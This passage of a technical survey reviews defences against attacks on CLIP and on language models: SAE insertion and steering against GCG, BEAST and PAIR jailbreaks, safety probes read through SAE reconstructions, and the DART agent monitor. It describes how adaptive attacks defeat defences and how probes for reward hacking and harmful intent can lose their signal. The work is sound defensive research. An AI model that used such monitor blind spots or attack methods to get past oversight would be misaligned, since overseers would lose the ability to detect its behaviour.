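CLIPure purifies the embedding because clean and attacked images differed much more there than in pixel space. That difference is little evidence of how it performs against an attacker who takes the purifier into account. The embedding is also the last vector CLIP computes for an image, so the caution about late layers applies to it. If an attacked image of a dog has an embedding like an ordinary cat's, the purifier has nothing to correct. The 0.1% is consistent with this explanation, although nobody has tested it for CLIPure.

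Other researchers have used CLIPure as a baseline. *MANI-Pure* (2025) lists its accuracy on CIFAR-10 as at least 83% under every attack in the comparison, so the error may have been copied along with the code.

### A robust accuracy above the clean accuracy

*ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025) corrects CLIP embeddings without modeling likelihood. It flips and rotates the image to make five altered copies and measures how the embedding shifts for each. If the shifts point in nearly the same direction, ATAC treats the image as attacked and moves its embedding along their average. Otherwise, it leaves the embedding alone.

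On CIFAR-10, ATAC's reported accuracy is 79.39% on clean images and 91.80% on images attacked at 4/255. True robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because an attacker can always leave the image unchanged. Su and Balogh explain that ATAC exploits a flaw in attacks that aim for any wrong class. Such an attack pushes the embedding away from the correct class, and the direction of the push can reveal that class and so help the classifier. They report that ATAC still did better than other defences against attacks that avoid the flaw and against adaptive attacks.

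*You Don't Protect if You Don't Expect* tested six recent defences that adjust CLIP as it processes each image, and found that all six fail under basic adaptive attacks. Each defence monitors a measurement that is supposed to differ between clean and attacked images, and uses it to decide whether to change CLIP's prediction. The paper's attack manipulates this measurement directly.

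## Sparse autoencoders inserted into language models as a defence

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds an activation from a few patterns in a large learned dictionary. Researchers developed SAEs to study what language models represent, not to defend them, and have released collections for many open models. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal, 2026) replaced the activation at one layer with an SAE's reconstruction in each of six models, and jailbreaks succeeded much less often. This is surprising because the autoencoders in Fortified Networks added almost no robustness when they were trained only to reconstruct.

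### What the later layers receive

Let h be an activation. In the form used by Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, a collection of more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, an SAE computes

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The encoder turns h into a much longer vector z, with one entry for each feature in the dictionary. The function σ sets most entries to zero. In Gemma Scope, σ keeps an entry only if it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature, while another common design keeps the K largest entries. Column i of W_dec, written dᵢ, is the direction for feature i. If only features 12 and 907 are active, with values 3 and 0.5, the reconstruction is ĥ = b_dec + 3d₁₂ + 0.5d₉₀₇.

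Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₀,

where ‖z‖₀ is the number of active features and λ sets the penalty for each one. Unlike a denoising autoencoder, the SAE gets no noisy or attacked copies in training. It simply loses whatever its few active features cannot express.

Researchers usually run an SAE alongside the model without changing the model's computation. Saiyed and colleagues replaced the residual-stream activation h with the SAE's reconstruction ĥ, so all later layers received ĥ without the error h − ĥ. They did not retrain the models or the SAEs.

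Replacing a language model's activations with sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructions makes it worse at predicting text. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), using a Gemma Scope reconstruction in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model raised the loss on web text by 0.89. If the loss uses the natural logarithm, as is usual, the probability of the correct next token fell by a factor of about 2.4 on average. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that GPT-4, with reconstructions from an SAE of 16 million features, predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. Lieberum and colleagues found that replacing the residual stream did more damage than replacing the output of a single component, probably because later layers receive everything through the residual stream.

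The usual quality score for SAEs, the share of activation variance they explain, can hide this damage. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B, and these explained 99.96% of the variance. A few extremely large values produced nearly all of that variance, along a single direction. The SAEs left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

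### Results on six models

Saiyed and colleagues tested models with 2 to 70 billion parameters on about 218 harmful requests each. Their two main attacks, GCG and BEAST, add optimised text to a request. GCG uses gradients, which pass through the SAE in the defended models, while BEAST tries candidate text on the model without using gradients. When each attack targeted the system under test, the median success rate for GCG was 55.0% without the SAE and 19.05% with it, and for BEAST it was 19.35% without and 9.7% with.

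The table gives the GCG results for each model. "Plain" means the harmful request without any added text. "Transferred" attacks were optimised on the undefended model, and "direct" attacks on the model with the SAE. The medians of these figures, 53.2% and 20.0%, differ slightly from the reported medians.

| Model | Undefended, plain | Undefended, direct | With SAE, plain | With SAE, transferred | With SAE, direct |
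|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 13.8% | 53.2% | 8.3% | 7.1% | 23.9% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 29.6% | 77.3% | 1.8% | 9.2% | 38.1% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 52.8% | 74.8% | 33.5% | 38.5% | 41.5% |
| Llama 8B | 18.8% | 49.5% | 26.1% | 22.5% | 14.2% |
| Llama 70B | 21.6% | 43.1% | 10.1% | 18.1% | 5.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 48.6% | 53.2% | 16.1% | 9.6% | 16.1% |

As expected, attacks that took the SAE into account did better on the Gemma models than those that did not. On both Llama models, the SAE-aware attacks did worse than the transferred attacks and the plain requests. An attacker would use whichever of the three works best. If we take the highest success rate for each defended model, the median is 25.0%, still less than half the undefended figure. An attacker who tried all three on every request could succeed more often.

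### Sparsity and depth

The fewer features the SAE used, the fewer transferred attacks succeeded. On Gemma-2 9B, with the SAE at layer 20, the success rate was 0.9% with about 11 active features, 3.2% with 36, 14.4% with 68, 15.6% with 138 and 21.2% with 310. On Llama 8B, the rate rose from 0.5% (one request) with 32 features to 2.3% (five requests) with 256.

Saiyed and colleagues call this a dose-response relationship, but it applies to an attacker who ignores the defence, like the one in MagNet's main tests. They gave no success rates for direct attacks at the different sparsity levels, but for Gemma-2 9B in the main test, the direct attack succeeded about four times as often as the transferred one. They also ran no capability benchmark, and a model limited to 11 features per token may be too impaired to answer any request usefully, harmful or not.

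The defence also tended to weaken when the SAE was placed deeper in the model. On Gemma-2 9B, which has 42 layers, transferred attacks succeeded 0.9% of the time with the SAE at layer 5, 13.9% at layer 20 and 51.4% at layer 35. On Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 0.0% at layer 7, 32.4% at layer 19 and 59.6% at layer 23, where the SAE gave no protection (the undefended rate was 58.8%). The trend was uneven, since the rate was 31.6% with the SAE at Qwen's layer 3. The failure in late layers fits Lamb and colleagues' caution that, by then, an attack may already have taken effect and left activations that look ordinary.

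The choice of SAE can matter more than either setting. At layer 19 of Llama 8B, transferred attacks succeeded 22.5% of the time with the SAE from the main test and 0.5% with one from another collection.

### More compliance with plain requests

With the main test's SAE, Llama 8B complied with 26.1% of plain harmful requests, up from 18.8%. With an SAE from the other collection at layer 27, it complied with 23.9%. Each figure has a standard error of about three points, so chance may explain part of the increase. If the increase is real, it's a serious drawback, because anyone can type a plain request, while the optimised attacks require skill and access to the model.

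Saiyed and colleagues also count Gemma-2 9B at layer 5 as an example. In that test, 12.2% of plain requests succeeded, compared with 1.8% in the main test and 29.6% on the undefended model.

One possible cause is that the SAE fails to reconstruct whatever makes the model refuse. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* examined a small Qwen chat model's "refusal direction", the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless instructions. An SAE trained on web text needed more than 32 features to reconstruct this direction better than a single feature from an SAE trained on chats. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the Gemma Scope SAEs were also trained on general text, and they reduced compliance with plain requests.

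Refusal may also be easy to disturb. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), pushing activations along the direction of a randomly chosen feature reduced refusals almost to zero.

Even where the SAE reduced harmful answers, the models may not have refused more often. Saiyed and colleagues also tested 1,500 ready-made jailbreak prompts and scored the answers in three ways. Adding the SAE lowered the jailbreaks' average success rate from 23.2% to 16.0% as judged by one classifier, and from 44.8% to 41.4% as judged by another. Under a simpler rule, which counts every answer without a refusal phrase as a success, the rate rose from 96.0% to 96.9%, so the SAE did not add refusals on these prompts. The answers may instead have become vaguer, less competent or incoherent.

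### Fewer weaknesses or a harder search

Saiyed and colleagues argue that the protection does not come from gradient masking, because the attacker has full access to gradients through the SAE. The weaker results for BEAST, which needs no gradients, seem to support this argument.

But BEAST hardly worked as an attack even on the undefended models. Its median success rate was 19.35%, compared with 25.6% for plain requests. It did worse than plain requests on four of the six models and exactly as well on a fifth. With the SAE, the median for plain requests fell by about half, to 13.1%, much as BEAST's did. The BEAST result may therefore reflect only how the SAE changes the models' answers to harmful requests in general.

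Gradients do pass through the SAE, but they carry less information than before. Away from the thresholds, the SAE's matrix of derivatives is

∂ĥ/∂h = W_dec D W_enc,

where D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active feature and a 0 for every other. With 11 active features, the gradient that reaches h is a combination of at most 11 directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions. A feature just below its threshold contributes nothing to the gradient, even if switching it on would change the model's answer. BPDA's rounding example had the same problem, since the gradient there was zero until a pixel crossed a boundary.

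The optimisation records are ambiguous. On Llama 8B, the similarity between successive gradients rose from 0.50 to 0.80 with the SAE, which Saiyed and colleagues describe as stagnation. The attack's loss, which is higher when the model gives the attacker's desired harmful answer a lower probability, rose from 0.82 to 1.08 on Llama 8B and from 0.38 to 0.61 on Gemma-2 9B. A higher loss could mean that fewer successful attacks exist, or that the search is worse at finding them. Inserting an SAE also makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text, and it may make the attacker's target text less probable for the same reason.

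Saiyed and colleagues propose that the SAE forces attacks through a "representational bottleneck". As evidence, they report that different attack texts activated similar sets of SAE features. The overlap (features active in both texts divided by features active in either) averaged 0.36 between attack texts and 0.09 between attack texts and random text, so the attacks do differ from random text. However, random texts overlapped with one another almost as much as attack texts did, at 0.33.

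On 50 requests, Saiyed and colleagues increased GCG from 500 steps to 1,500 and concluded that longer optimisation does not easily get past the SAE, because attacks optimised on the undefended models still did no better against it. Those attacks were not optimised against the SAE, so running them for longer does not test whether optimisation can get past it. When they optimised attacks through Llama's SAE for longer and tried them on the undefended Llama, success rose from 24% to 64%, so the search was clearly unfinished at 500 steps. They did not report how often the longer attacks succeeded on the defended model, which would have helped to settle the question.

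A better test could begin with that measurement. The attack should start from the best transferred text, so that it does at least as well as an attack that ignores the defence, and run with several restarts until more steps stop helping. The attacker should also try substitute gradients, computed as if the SAE returned its input or through a less sparse SAE, and check every candidate on the real system. If the substitutes raise the success rate, the SAE's own gradients were weakening the attack.

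It would also help to remove the difficulty of searching through text. An embedding-space attack avoids this difficulty by directly changing the vectors that represent the tokens, and *Training with Honeypots* (2026) uses such attacks as worst-case stress tests. They can expose a weakness that the original evaluation missed. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) reports that, after three changes, an existing embedding-space attack succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers, a defence that retrains a model to alter its internal representations of harmful content.

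But *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) found that such attacks succeed against practically every defence unless the attacker is restricted. Its tests let the attacker control only some of the numbers in each vector, for example 112 of 3,584 in Gemma 2 9B. A test of the SAE could apply the same limits with and without it. If the SAE removes weaknesses, an attacker should need control of more numbers to reach the same success rate, even with the best search available. If the difference disappears as the search improves, the SAE was only making the search harder. The test should count incoherent answers separately, or damage to the model will look like robustness.

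### Steering selected features instead

Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, also used existing SAEs, but kept the original activation and shifted only selected features. Their method, CC-Delta, learns from pairs of prompts, each made up of a harmful request and the same request inside a jailbreak. It compares the average feature values in the two prompts, using only the words of the request itself. It keeps features that change consistently across the training pairs, ranks them, and uses the top n.

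Let Δ be the average change in feature values from the jailbreak version back to the plain request, m a vector with a 1 for each selected feature and a 0 for the rest, and α the strength. CC-Delta adds α(m ⊙ Δ) to z, where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, decodes the result and then adds back the reconstruction error h − ĥ. The reconstruction cancels out, leaving

h̃ = h + αW_dec(m ⊙ Δ).

The defence therefore adds one fixed vector to the activation. Developers need the SAE to choose the vector, but not to run the model.

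In the table, safety is 100% minus the average harmfulness score of the answers. Assogba and colleagues measured knowledge, instruction following and fluency, and the steering results use the strongest setting that lowered none of the three by more than 10 points. "Dense steering" adds the average difference between the original activations, without an SAE. The filter is a commercial moderation service that screens prompts. In the PAIR attack, a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt in response to the target's answers.

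| Model | Attacks | Undefended | Dense steering | CC-Delta | Prompt filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 12 fixed methods | 53.9% | 60.4% | 63.3% | 82.2% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 12 fixed methods | 56.2% | 70.1% | 70.5% | 84.3% |
| Llama 8B | 12 fixed methods | 67.5% | 67.4% | 74.1% | 82.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12 fixed methods | 53.3% | 57.3% | 70.4% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-2 2B | PAIR | 22.0% | 24.4% | 29.6% | 39.1% |
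| Gemma-2 9B | PAIR | 19.4% | 21.8% | 25.2% | 38.5% |
| Llama 8B | PAIR | 17.3% | 18.3% | 32.0% | 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | PAIR | 17.3% | 21.1% | 36.4% | 39.4% |

CC-Delta did better than dense steering, although it was trained on only five of the twelve fixed methods. The filter did better than both at this setting, but Assogba and colleagues assumed it had no effect on harmless use and did not measure how many harmless prompts it would block. CC-Delta can reach higher safety when larger losses are allowed. With losses of up to 25 points, its safety under PAIR was between 62.9% and 67.5% on three of the models and 34.1% on Gemma-2 9B.

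At the strongest setting, CC-Delta scored 99.3% for safety on Llama 8B and zero for fluency. A model that produces nonsense can score almost perfectly on this safety measure, so the lack of a capability test is a serious gap in Saiyed and colleagues' results.

In *REINS*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026) separately counted answers that collapsed into degenerate text. On disguised harmful requests, an earlier SAE steering method cut harmful answers from 90.3% to 43.7%, but 20.3% of its answers collapsed. REINS suppresses features that support the harmful answer and strengthens features linked to refusal. It cut harmful answers to 26.3%, while 63.7% of answers were refusals and 2.7% collapsed. Applying it only to prompts that looked risky gave nearly the same safety and left general knowledge scores almost unchanged. Ding and colleagues had refined the requests on the undefended model, so they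 did not test REINS against an adaptive attack.

Assogba and colleagues did not try a gradient-based attack either. A fixed vector cannot mask gradients, so such an attack would be easy to run on CC-Delta.

Steering differed from insertion in two respects. Across 13 Gemma Scope SAEs, Assogba and colleagues found no consistent link between the number of active features and the quality of the defence. This makes sense because CC-Delta adds back whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. They also found that jailbreaks often work by suppressing features. The 25 top-ranked features on Llama 8B were all weaker inside a jailbreak, and 19 of them were never active there. CC-Delta can add such features back, but an SAE that only reconstructs the activation would not be expected to restore them.

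CC-Delta also lets a monitor recover the original activation h exactly at the layer where it acts, by subtracting the known steering vector. Even without that subtraction, a linear probe's logit shifts by the same amount on every steered token, so a new threshold can correct for it. After an SAE insertion, a probe that has only the reconstruction ĥ cannot recover h.

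## What safety probes lose when they read reconstructed activations

Once an SAE has replaced an activation h with its reconstruction ĥ, a linear probe can use only the part of its signal that survives in ĥ. The probe's score is the product of its weight vector w and the activation, so it splits exactly into two parts:

w·h = w·ĥ + w·(h − ĥ).

A probe that reads an SAE's reconstruction receives only the part of the signal that the SAE reconstructs. The rest is lost with the reconstruction error. The size of this loss depends on the property the probe detects, and researchers have measured it for only a few properties.

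### Harmful intent

The most direct measurement comes from a 2025 Google DeepMind research update, in which Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful intent in prompts to the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model. The correct label depended on what the user wanted, regardless of whether the model would comply. Some harmful requests came inside jailbreaks, and some harmless prompts included harmful text but asked for something innocuous, such as a count of its words.

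The researchers trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on two other sets. One had the same sources and disguises as the training set. The other had 3,850 prompts from different sources, with jailbreaks and harmless disguises absent from the training set. The first row of the table gives the probe's AUC on the original activations. The lower rows give the drop in AUC when the researchers trained and tested the probe on reconstructions instead.

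| What the probe reads | Training prompts | Similar new prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Loss with a Gemma Scope SAE | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Loss with an SAE further trained on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

With the Gemma Scope SAE, the drop in the probe's performance was about 27 times as large on unfamiliar prompts as on prompts similar to its training data. Given one harmful and one harmless prompt from the unfamiliar set, the probe reading reconstructions scored the harmless one higher about one time in twenty, while the ordinary probe did so about one time in a thousand. A developer who tested the probe only on prompts like its training data would have concluded that the SAE did not make it worse.

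These figures also come from a favourable case, because each probe was trained on reconstructions. If a developer inserts an SAE into a model with existing probes, probes trained on the original activations h would be applied to the reconstructions ĥ, and the loss could be larger.

Smith and colleagues also trained probes on the SAE's features instead of its reconstructions. No single feature could separate even the training prompts. Probes that combined about 20 features separated them almost perfectly but did worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar prompts. This surprised the researchers, who had expected a probe with a few meaningful features to generalise better by ignoring accidental patterns in the training data. They suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, that the SAE may lack some of the directions that matter, or that its features may represent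 accidental patterns just as well as real ones.

The comparison was slightly biased against the SAE because the ordinary probe also benefited from it. By inspecting the SAE's features, the researchers noticed that only their harmless prompts contained questions, and they corrected this before training any probe.

### Other tasks and newer tests

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested probes built on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether one sentence implies another. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between the two classes and trained a classifier on them. They then tested whether adding this SAE probe to five ordinary kinds of probe improved results when they chose the probe that did best on validation data for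 each task. The SAE probe was chosen on 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding it slightly lowered the average test score. It also did not help on average when training examples were few, when one class was rare or when some labels were wrong.

The SAE probes also tended to generalise worse on eight tasks in which the test data differed from the training data. In one task, a single feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 on French translations of the prompts, because it did not respond to the French phrase.

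These tests do not isolate the effect of projection, because a probe limited to 128 features also misses whatever the other features contain. They do show that SAEs with more active features gave better probes. In Saiyed and colleagues' tests, however, SAEs with fewer active features blocked more of the jailbreaks designed for the undefended model. If both results hold for the same system, a developer who makes the SAE sparser to stop such attacks also makes the probes that rely on it less accurate.

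Two tests are broadly consistent with these results. In *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026), a probe for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) was less accurate on SAE features than on original activations, though its weights were easier to interpret. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared deception probes on Gemma-2 27B and found no clear overall advantage for SAE features, although these features improved some scores in one setting, where the deception overlapped with other safety-related signals.

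### A probe whose signal was mostly in the error

The loss can be much larger than it was for harmful intent. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) measures each term of the equation at the start of this section for a published reward-hacking probe that reads layer 20 of Qwen3-8B. Reward hacking here means writing code that passes the visible tests by hard-coding their answers. The probe's score on the original activations was 3.84. The SAE's reconstruction preserved only 1.00 of that, or 26%, and the other 2.84 came from the error.

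Removing the 50 features that contributed most to the reconstructed score changed 32.7% of the probe's decisions on reconstructions but only 2.1% on the original activations. The original probe therefore relied mainly on information that the SAE did not represent.

If the scores for honest code and hard-coded solutions shrank in the same proportion, a lower threshold would restore the probe's decisions. But a monitor that kept its old threshold after an SAE was inserted could miss most of the hard-coded solutions.

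The SAE did better with a probe for truthfulness on Gemma-2 9B. When Tiwari and colleagues removed the probe's whole direction from the activations, the model changed its true-or-false answer on 18.1% of statements. Removing 16 SAE features changed it on 12.1%, so the SAE had captured much of that direction's effect on the model's answers.

A developer cannot determine which of these cases applies from general measures of reconstruction quality. The Gemma SAE's average squared error was 21% of the normalised total. An SAE with an error of that size could completely lose a direction that carries 1% of the total and that a probe might depend on. To find out, the developer has to compute w·ĥ and w·(h − ĥ) for each probe.

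### Why the SAE's training data matters

An SAE has a limited number of features, and training allocates them where they reduce the average error most. A concept that is rare in the training data contributes little to that average, so the SAE may not have a feature for it.

*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* tested this in 2024 on the refusal direction of a small Qwen chat model. The researchers trained two SAEs with the same settings and number of tokens, one on web text and one on conversations with chatbots. The web SAE needed far more features to reconstruct the refusal direction, and its closest single feature responded to harmful words such as "bomb" wherever they appeared. The chat SAE had a feature for the end of a harmful request, which is where a refusal would begin. The researchers think the web SAE didn't learn this narrower concept because web text often mentions harm but rarely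 contains harmful instructions.

Standard quality scores showed only a modest difference. On conversations, the chat SAE explained 81% of the variance and the web SAE 75%.

The SAE's training data also mattered more than the model that produced the activations. An SAE trained on the base model's activations from chats reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations from web text. These results come from one model with half a billion parameters and one SAE for each combination of data and model, so the size of the effect could differ elsewhere.

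Smith and colleagues' results suggest that better data solves only part of the problem. Further training on chats reduced the loss on unfamiliar prompts from 0.048 to 0.039. Adding the probe's own training prompts to the SAE's data made no significant difference.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found the same preference for frequent concepts in artificial data with 3,200 known features. In the simplest test, three of four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features (only 3 in one case). The fourth design, which keeps a fixed number of features active, recovered 99.9%. In a harder test, that design recovered 43% and the others between 7% and 9%, with a bias towards the most frequent features.

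### What the reconstruction error contains

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes early evidence, found by Gurnee in 2024, that SAE reconstruction error is not random, so a probe may not be able to average it away over many tokens. Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small either with SAE reconstructions or with random vectors at the same distance from the originals. The reconstructions changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random vectors did. The SAE's errors were therefore concentrated in directions that affect the output more than most random directions do.

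*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* then used a linear function of the original activation to predict the error. The function predicted about half of the error vector and more than 90% of the variation in its length. The rest of the error vector seemed to be different in kind, with fewer features that the SAE had yet to learn. Larger SAEs mostly had trouble reconstructing the same passages as smaller ones.

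A systematic error removes similar information across tokens, so averaging a probe's scores over a conversation would not restore it. The error's length is also predictable, so a long error may only mean that the passage is of a type that SAEs generally reconstruct badly. An alarm based on the error's length would need to compare it with the length on ordinary passages of the same type.

Those experiments used early SAEs, and newer ones leave smaller errors. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained SAEs for Gemma-2 9B only on clinical text. On clinical text, these SAEs left a smaller error than Gemma Scope's general SAEs, and less of the error was linearly predictable. The general SAEs had therefore missed structure that an SAE trained on clinical text could learn.

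Delisle and Tan reduced the error differently, by subtracting the component along the direction that dominates the variance, training the SAE on the remainder, and adding the component back after reconstruction. The SAE reconstructed the remainder more accurately because it no longer used features to represent the dominant direction. Most of the gain remained when they counted the extra component against the limit on active features.

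Lower reconstruction error has not yet clearly improved probes, so developers should not assume that it will. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs released between 2023 and 2024 and found a slight but statistically insignificant upward trend in probe accuracy. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) improved the reconstructions of an SAE for a small model, but average probe accuracy on eight tasks rose only from 93.69% to 93.71%. Those probes used the full set of features, and the tasks may have been too easy to reveal a gain.

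### Removing ordinary variation instead

A monitor can also do the opposite of projection by discarding the directions in which ordinary activations vary and reading what is left. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a monitor, called DART, for AI agents that work through many steps. DART adds up evidence over the whole task because an attacker can divide a harmful task into steps that each look harmless.

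Let hᵢ be the agent's activation before it receives a new piece of context, such as a user message or a tool's output, and let δᵢ = hᵢ₊₁ − hᵢ be the resulting change. The monitor starts with a direction w, the average change in harmful runs minus the average change in harmless ones. It adds up the scores w·δᵢ and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold.

The trouble with this plain version is that harmless changes also have small scores along w, and over a long task these can add up to more than the attack contributes. DART therefore removes from w the average harmless change and the main directions in which harmless changes vary. If P is the projection onto the removed directions, and these are at right angles to one another, the new score is

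(w − Pw)·δ = w·(δ − Pδ).

The right-hand side is the old probe applied to a reconstruction error, where the "reconstruction" Pδ keeps only ordinary variation. Inserting an SAE gives a probe the reconstruction and discards the error. DART does the reverse, and because it changes only the monitor's weights, the agent still computes with the original activations.

Wang and colleagues tested DART on two benchmarks. In ASEval, harmful instructions appear in about a quarter of the steps of an otherwise harmless task. In MT-AgentRisk, every step advances the attack. The table compares the plain direction with the cleaned one.

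| Model | ASEval, AUC | ASEval, attacks caught | MT-AgentRisk, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.712 → 0.958 | 33% → 78% | 0% → 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.644 → 0.897 | 25% → 75% | 12% → 5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.603 → 0.979 | 7% → 75% | 15% → 5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.573 → 0.946 | 12% → 85% | 35% → 17% |
| Mistral-24B | 0.710 → 0.943 | 40% → 60% | 28% → 28% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.651 → 0.942 | 10% → 78% | 30% → 17% |

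The large gains were all on ASEval, where a few harmful steps had been hard to detect among many harmless ones. On MT-AgentRisk, the plain direction already caught every attack, so cleaning could only reduce false alarms, which it did on four of the six models. Mistral's false-alarm rate stayed at 28%, although Wang and colleagues had set the threshold to flag about 10% of harmless runs.

On Qwen3-8B, the first direction removed was the average harmless change, which mostly reflected how far the task had progressed. The next directions separated tool outputs from user messages, and later ones separated one tool from another. Removing only the average raised the AUC from 0.712 to 0.750, and removing one more direction raised it to 0.912. The improvement levelled off after about 8 to 16 directions.

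DART cannot detect changes that lie entirely within the directions it removes. An attack that differs from normal work only in which tools the agent uses, or in what order, could barely change the score. The minor-direction detector that Carlini and Wagner tested had a similar weakness on CIFAR-10. DART also needs examples of harmful runs to compute w, so it works better as a probe for a known kind of danger than as a general anomaly detector.

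### Anomalies outside the training data

Nearly all these studies tested properties that researchers had named in advance and could label, such as harmful intent or hard-coded answers. Even the "unfamiliar" prompts in Smith and colleagues' tests contained a familiar property in new forms. By contrast, when an anomaly is absent from both the SAE's and the probe's training data, nothing in training would have led the SAE to learn a feature for it, so the SAE must either leave it in the error or approximate it with features for something else. A monitor that reads only ĥ would miss the anomaly in the first case and might classify it as something ordinary in the second.

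The closest before-and-after comparison for anomalies comes from factory inspection. In *Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability*, De Santis, Leo and Brambilla (2026) used PatchCore, a detector that divides a product photograph into patches and measures how far each patch's activations are from the nearest example in a store of normal ones. They trained a small SAE to reconstruct this difference. Over 40 product categories, the detector's average AUC was 0.872 with the full difference, 0.870 with the reconstruction error alone and 0.837 with the reconstruction alone. Discarding the error therefore hurt detection much more than discarding the reconstruction.

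De Santis and colleagues also edited the SAE's features, suppressing those that seemed to represent harmless variation and amplifying those that seemed to represent faults. This raised the AUC to 0.886 when they kept the SAE's reconstruction error. Without it, the AUC was 0.855, lower than the original detector's. They recommend keeping the error because new faults may not resemble any in the SAE's training data.

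Half of the SAE's training images showed defective products, so an SAE trained only on normal products might lose more. But this one had only 64 features and reconstructed new images poorly, so a larger one might have lost less. The effect also varied between products. In a separate benchmark, using the reconstruction alone improved detection by about 10% on circuit boards and worsened it by about 15% on metal parts.

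Some researchers use SAEs to detect unfamiliar inputs. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) treats a large reconstruction error, or an unusually large number of active features, as a sign that a language model is processing something unlike its training data, and applies this to jailbreaks. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) trains SAEs on an image classifier's activations for ordinary data and scores new images from the features alone. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) models how features normally change from layer to layer on permitted topics and flags text that departs from the pattern. This method doesn't need labelled examples of forbidden topics.

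Such detectors do receive inputs that nobody labelled for them, but an off-topic question may still be in-distribution for the language model and for an SAE trained on general text. A stricter test would exclude one kind of anomaly from all the training data, then run the same monitor on h, on ĥ and on the error. De Santis and colleagues make a comparison of this form, but they use photographs of products and include some faults in the training set.

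## A diffusion model of language-model activations

A sparse autoencoder describes each activation as a sum of a few features and loses the rest. A diffusion model learns which activations are common without assuming that structure. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained such a model, the Generative Latent Prior (GLP), on one billion activations. The GLP cleans an activation by adding noise and then removing it, as DiffPure does with images. In their experiments, the researchers themselves, rather than an attacker, had altered the activations to change how a language model behaves, and they used the GLP to try to improve the altered model's text.

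### Activation steering

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations while it runs. To make a model more cheerful, for example, a researcher can record its activations on cheerful texts and on neutral ones, and subtract the neutral average from the cheerful average. The difference v points from neutral towards cheerful. At each token, the researcher then replaces the activation h with

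h + αv,

where α sets the strength of the push. This needs no retraining, but it does need access to the model's internals, which users of a commercial chatbot don't have.

Choosing α is difficult. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), weak steering had little effect and strong steering made the output incoherent. Luo and colleagues found that the added vector often has to be at least as long as the activation. Adding a vector that large can move the activation into a region the later layers were never trained on. When Luo's team steered a model towards the topic of scientific testing methods, it kept repeating the same few words about determining a method.

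### What the GLP learns

Luo and colleagues recorded the residual stream at a middle layer of two Llama models, with 1 and 8 billion parameters, as the models processed web pages. The GLP treats each token's activation as a separate example, with no information about neighbouring tokens.

Let z₀ be an activation, rescaled so that every coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1, and let ε be Gaussian noise. Training mixes the two:

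z_t = (1 − t)z₀ + tε.

At t = 0 the activation is intact, and at t = 1 only noise is left. As t increases, z_t moves in a straight line from the activation to the noise, with the constant velocity

u = ε − z₀.

The network receives z_t and t and learns to predict u, with the squared error as its loss. As with any denoiser, its best prediction is an average over the possibilities. To remove noise, the GLP follows the predicted velocity û backwards, from t to a slightly smaller t′:

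z_t′ = z_t + (t′ − t)û.

Researchers call this version of diffusion flow matching.

### Projecting a steered activation

The projection of a steered activation takes five steps:

1. Add αv to the activation.
2. Rescale the result as in training.
3. Mix it with noise at t = 0.5, so that half of the steered activation and an equal weight of noise remain.
4. Reduce t from 0.5 to 0 through 20 evenly spaced values, predicting the velocity and moving the vector each time.
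5. Undo the rescaling and pass the result to the next layer.

At t = 0.5, the noise in each coordinate is as large as that coordinate's ordinary variation, so it may seem surprising that any steering survives. A simplified case shows how it can. Suppose ordinary activations were Gaussian, with variance s² in the direction of the push. If the predictions were exact and the steps very small, the share of the push that survived would be

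s/√(s² + σ²),

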